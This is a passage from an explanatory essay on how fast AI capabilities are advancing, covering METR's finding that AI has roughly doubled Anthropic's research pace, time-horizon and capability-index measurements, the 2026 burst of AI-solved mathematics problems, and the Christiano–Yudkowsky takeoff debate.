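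METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and that other factors had helped start it in late 2025. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

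Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The published estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and it falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes other developers' models. The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

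If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. To double overall progress without extra growth in compute, software has to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Software research depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or about four to nine times.
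3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need an even larger speed-up to keep the same pace, perhaps about ten times.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, stresses that a tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is very different from giving each one a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation changes a lot if experiments matter more than labour.

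Another estimate, by Thomas Kwa, starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, eight times the code implies about 2.8 times the research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Engineers might be testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often, and AI-written code might be longer or less valuable than the code people used to write.

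Cotra's third step also explains why a doubling in the pace of progress does not show that an explosion has begun. If AI made researchers ten times faster and then stopped improving, progress would jump to a new rate and gradually slow as ideas became harder to find. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must raise research productivity enough to more than offset that slowdown. Cotra thinks this may be happening, and says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside forecasters, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. One year of faster progress is little data for such an extrapolation, particularly at a company whose staff and computing power were also growing.

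Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is crossed when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers an earlier date, mid-July. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's models at that time posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

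Some developers have begun to discuss limiting the pace of AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit to stopping at a series of limits until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough to continue. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on pretraining loss. This loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss whatever a model gains from amplify-and-train loops at that stage.

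AI helps with some parts of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solve few complex debugging problems. An optimisation problem has a measurable score, so an AI can try something, see whether the score improves, and try again.

Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic tested this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. For each pair, an AI has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Models scored between 41 and 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored only 48 percent at a low-effort setting, so this kind of judgement seems to depend partly on how long a model thinks.

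The test exaggerates the human advantage somewhat. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their answers, but the models could not. The test also includes only judgements that people felt strongly about. Before these steps, researchers agreed with the labels only 53 percent of the time. Low scores could therefore mean that models have poor judgement, or that they have different preferences on a question where experts barely agree.

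Automated safety research may fall behind automated capabilities research because its results are harder to check. A company can find out within days whether a new training method improves a test score, but it may not learn for a long time whether a safety method would work in a much stronger model. If AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold and safety research only twofold, the steps between models will be as small as before, but developers will have less time to understand each model.

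## How smooth measured AI progress has been

If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, the change should start to appear in measurements that outsiders can check. These measurements show very different patterns of progress. The broadest index of AI capabilities has risen fairly steadily since 2024, while the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Solutions to famous mathematical problems came in a burst in 2026, and AI has barely affected world output.

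### One score from many tests

A single test is a poor guide to long-term progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 50 tests of varying difficulty into one scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains how it works. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

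score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The value α sets how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the test's difficulty scores 88 percent and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 percent, so the first is 3 units more capable than the second. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to the scores of about 200 models. Most models have scores on only a minority of the tests, but there is enough overlap to place them all on one scale.

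The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a model that scores 165 is not 10 percent more capable than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Fable 5.2 also scored 24 points more than GPT-5 had fifteen months before, whereas the earlier rate would have added about 18. The best score was therefore a few months ahead of its trend, a small deviation compared with the jumps Yudkowsky has in mind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record within days, so no company had a clear lead.

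### The length of tasks

METR measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model should succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

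The time horizon doubled about every seven months for several years, then began doubling faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) compared the doubling times up to August 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year.

| Period | Days for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 | 3.3-fold |
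| 2024 | 185 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate from early 2026 | about 110 | 10-fold |

Greenblatt had thought developers might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning. They did expand it, but he saw no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

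The next surprise was in the other direction. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the plausible range for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had just enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. By May, its staff warned that they could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this collection.

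In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

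The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR happened to time unusually fast or slow people, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3.

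Steady doubling of the time horizon may not mean steady growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a constant rate would seem to speed up as its horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30.

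Lewis thinks the exponential growth may be due more to how people work than to how AI improves, because a person's working time rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might answer in an hour a question that would take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing horizon.

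The apparent size of an AI advance depends on the unit used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That 426-minute increase was larger than all earlier gains combined, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lewis finds that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's tasks, so the update raised the share of tasks solved by about 8 percentage points.

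### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change in trend using four measures: the capabilities index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a set of mathematics tests, and the programming test WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

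If this is right, progress was not perfectly continuous even on the smoothest measures. A new method caused an immediate jump in performance and also changed the rate of improvement, so the error in any extrapolation from 2023 would have grown each month.

Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, at about the same time as the models that were best at them. The newer tests also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's collection similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens about where models pass from one set to the other. WeirdML, which is a single test, shows no acceleration. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, and WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Still, the index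 and the horizon could share a distortion, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration.

The same doubt applies to the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. In November 2026, LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph of the company's models without its trend lines (*dprkay's Shortform*). A jump when Mythos, a new and larger family of models, arrived could not explain the data by itself, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. With so few models to plot, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from faster progress afterwards.

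### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing marking

Researchers had already argued over whether individual abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including simple arithmetic, on which smaller language models did little better than chance and larger ones did well. They called the abilities behind these results emergent. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the suddenness came mainly from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed cases appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

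Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 percent to 80, 95 and then 99 percent. Its chance of getting the whole number right rises from 0.1 percent to 11, 60 and then 90 percent. Marking only whole answers therefore makes steady improvement on single digits look like an ability appearing from almost nothing.

This supports Christiano's view that many apparent jumps reflect smooth underlying progress, and it gives forecasters something to track before an ability appears. But the jump in usefulness is real even if the change inside the model was gradual, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is of little use, and a break-in that fails at the last step gets the attacker nothing.

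By 2026 the dispute had moved from single tests to the indices that combine them. Lewis argues that no available scale can establish whether equal steps in a score are equal steps in ability. Even the Epoch index gets its spacing from an S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose, and other curves fit the data about as well. The scores usually show which of two models is better, but not whether the latest improvement was larger than the one before. If so, the question of whether ability "really" grew smoothly or jumped has no definite answer, although questions about particular results still do.

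### The burst of results in mathematics

The most dramatic results were in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent come with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and produced results on roughly 9 percent of them. An average result took about three hours of the computation behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

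On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

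The capabilities index showed no comparable jump. A simple model shows how steady progress could still produce such a burst. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 7. An AI solves every problem whose difficulty is at or below its ability, which rises by 5 points every four months.

| Month | Ability | Problems solved so far | Newly solved |
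|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 9 | – |
| 4 | 85 | 64 | 55 |
| 8 | 90 | 306 | 242 |
| 12 | 95 | 950 | 644 |
| 16 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,050 |

The AI improves by the same amount in each period, but it solves almost twenty times as many new problems in the last period as in the first. The burst would fade once the AI had passed the difficulty level where problems are most concentrated. Human mathematicians have left a large backlog of problems that were slightly too hard for them or that too few of them had time to try. An AI that reaches that level can try them all at once, because a company can run as many copies as it can pay for.

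Some of the suddenness came from the timing of publication. OpenAI released hundreds of results together, so work that would otherwise have appeared over a longer period came out on a single day in October. Counts of solved problems also depend on how carefully people keep track. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of these had been solved years earlier.

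Warning signs preceded the burst. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes models that struggled with school mathematics in mid-2024 but, by the end of 2025, were solving problems meant for top experts and had settled several of Erdős's problems. Epoch AI thought they would probably soon solve problems that no person had solved. Christiano would expect this sequence of increasingly capable precursors.

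Yudkowsky can point out that the precursors had far less than a proportionate effect. AI's solutions to a few of Erdős's problems attracted little attention outside the field, and less than a year later AI had settled the most famous question in mathematics. To foresee this from the index alone, an observer would have needed to know what level on it the important problems required. Similarly, steady growth in dangerous abilities gives useful warning only if somebody has worked out in advance what level of ability a given kind of harm requires.

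So far the burst has stayed largely within mathematics. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

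*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and much of it depends on knowledge of a particular project. The same rise in measured ability can therefore have a very large effect in one field and a modest one in another.

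### Jumps in earlier technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 38 trends from the history of technology. Its researchers extended each past trend and counted how many years of progress at the old rate had arrived at once. They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress.

Some of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The first aircraft able to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was far faster than any ship, so the record time for the crossing fell abruptly. Aircraft had been improving for years, but that progress did not affect the record until one could make the whole trip. Other jumps were in qualities of limited value, such as the altitude reached by shells from the Paris Gun of 1918, which fired them 40 kilometres into the air but had little military use. People often cite AlexNet, the image-recognition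 network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, as a jump, but it did not make the list.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so finding ten events in 38 trends does not show how often jumps usually happen. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and put the chance of a discontinuity in a given technology at 24 percent. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5 percent. He argued that AI is an old field, and that predicting a jump close to human level is more specific than predicting a jump at some point. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that such frequencies help at all. He argued that someone forecasting the power of the first atomic bomb should have studied nuclear physics, not the history of the steam engine. Shah replied that the bomb relied on entirely new physics, and that he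 saw nothing comparable in AI.

By AI Impacts' measure, the burst in mathematics was large but not among the most extreme cases. It brought more than 34 years of progress at the old rate, well short of a century, and was spread over six months. The number of famous problems solved also captures only part of what mathematicians value, much as the height a shell reaches captures only part of what matters in a war.

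One critic of Christiano suggested that a new idea more often changes the slope of a trend than its level, because the first version is usually crude. Christiano largely agreed, saying that people in a large field normally notice a new technology and start to invest in it before it overtakes the old one. Reasoning models fit this description fairly well, with a modest jump followed by a steeper climb. But an extrapolation made before the new idea will still fail, and a faster new trend gives people less time to notice it.

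### Scoring the forecasts

The clearest test that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on was the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold by 2025 at less than 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. AI reached gold in the summer of 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better.

The result was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's, so a reader who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won, the same reader would have moved only from 50 to about 52 percent in Christiano's favour. Christiano had also given a less than 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. In 2025 that was the sixth problem, which neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved, so he did well on that question.

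Both men had thought gold unlikely, which suggests that both underestimated the pace of progress. But the medals could have come from either a jump in capability or a smooth trend that was steeper than they expected.

Yudkowsky has since revised parts of his position. He wrote that simple designs had generalised well and improved quickly with more computing power, which put reality even further from Hanson's side of their debate than Yudkowsky's own position had been. He had expected rapid gains to require an AI that improved itself, but he now thought that scaling alone could bring them "well before anything like a FOOM started", so AI might spend a while at interesting levels below superintelligence. He also conceded that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

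These concessions bring his view of the approach to human level closer to Christiano's. They don't undermine his main prediction, because he can still expect an explosion once AI takes over its own improvement.

### What world output shows

Christiano's own test is economic growth, which has changed very little. The International Monetary Fund estimated that world output grew 3.3 percent in 2024, and in late 2025 it forecast slightly slower growth for 2025 and 2026. At 3.2 percent a year, output would grow by about 13 percent in four years, whereas his slow takeoff requires it to double in that time.

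Some participants conclude that takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun, so there has been little chance to see whether it will be slow. Others reply that it has begun in a form nobody modelled, because AI is already speeding up programming and mathematics while remaining far from human level in some respects. The first group is right by Christiano's definition, which requires economic growth that has not yet appeared, and steady progress on the capabilities index is not a substitute for that growth.

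His forecast now depends heavily on when the most powerful AI arrives. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2029. That would count as a slow takeoff only if output had already doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If output grows by about 3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. People who expect AI to transform the economy within two or three years are therefore mostly predicting a fast takeoff by his test, even if the models themselves improve smoothly.
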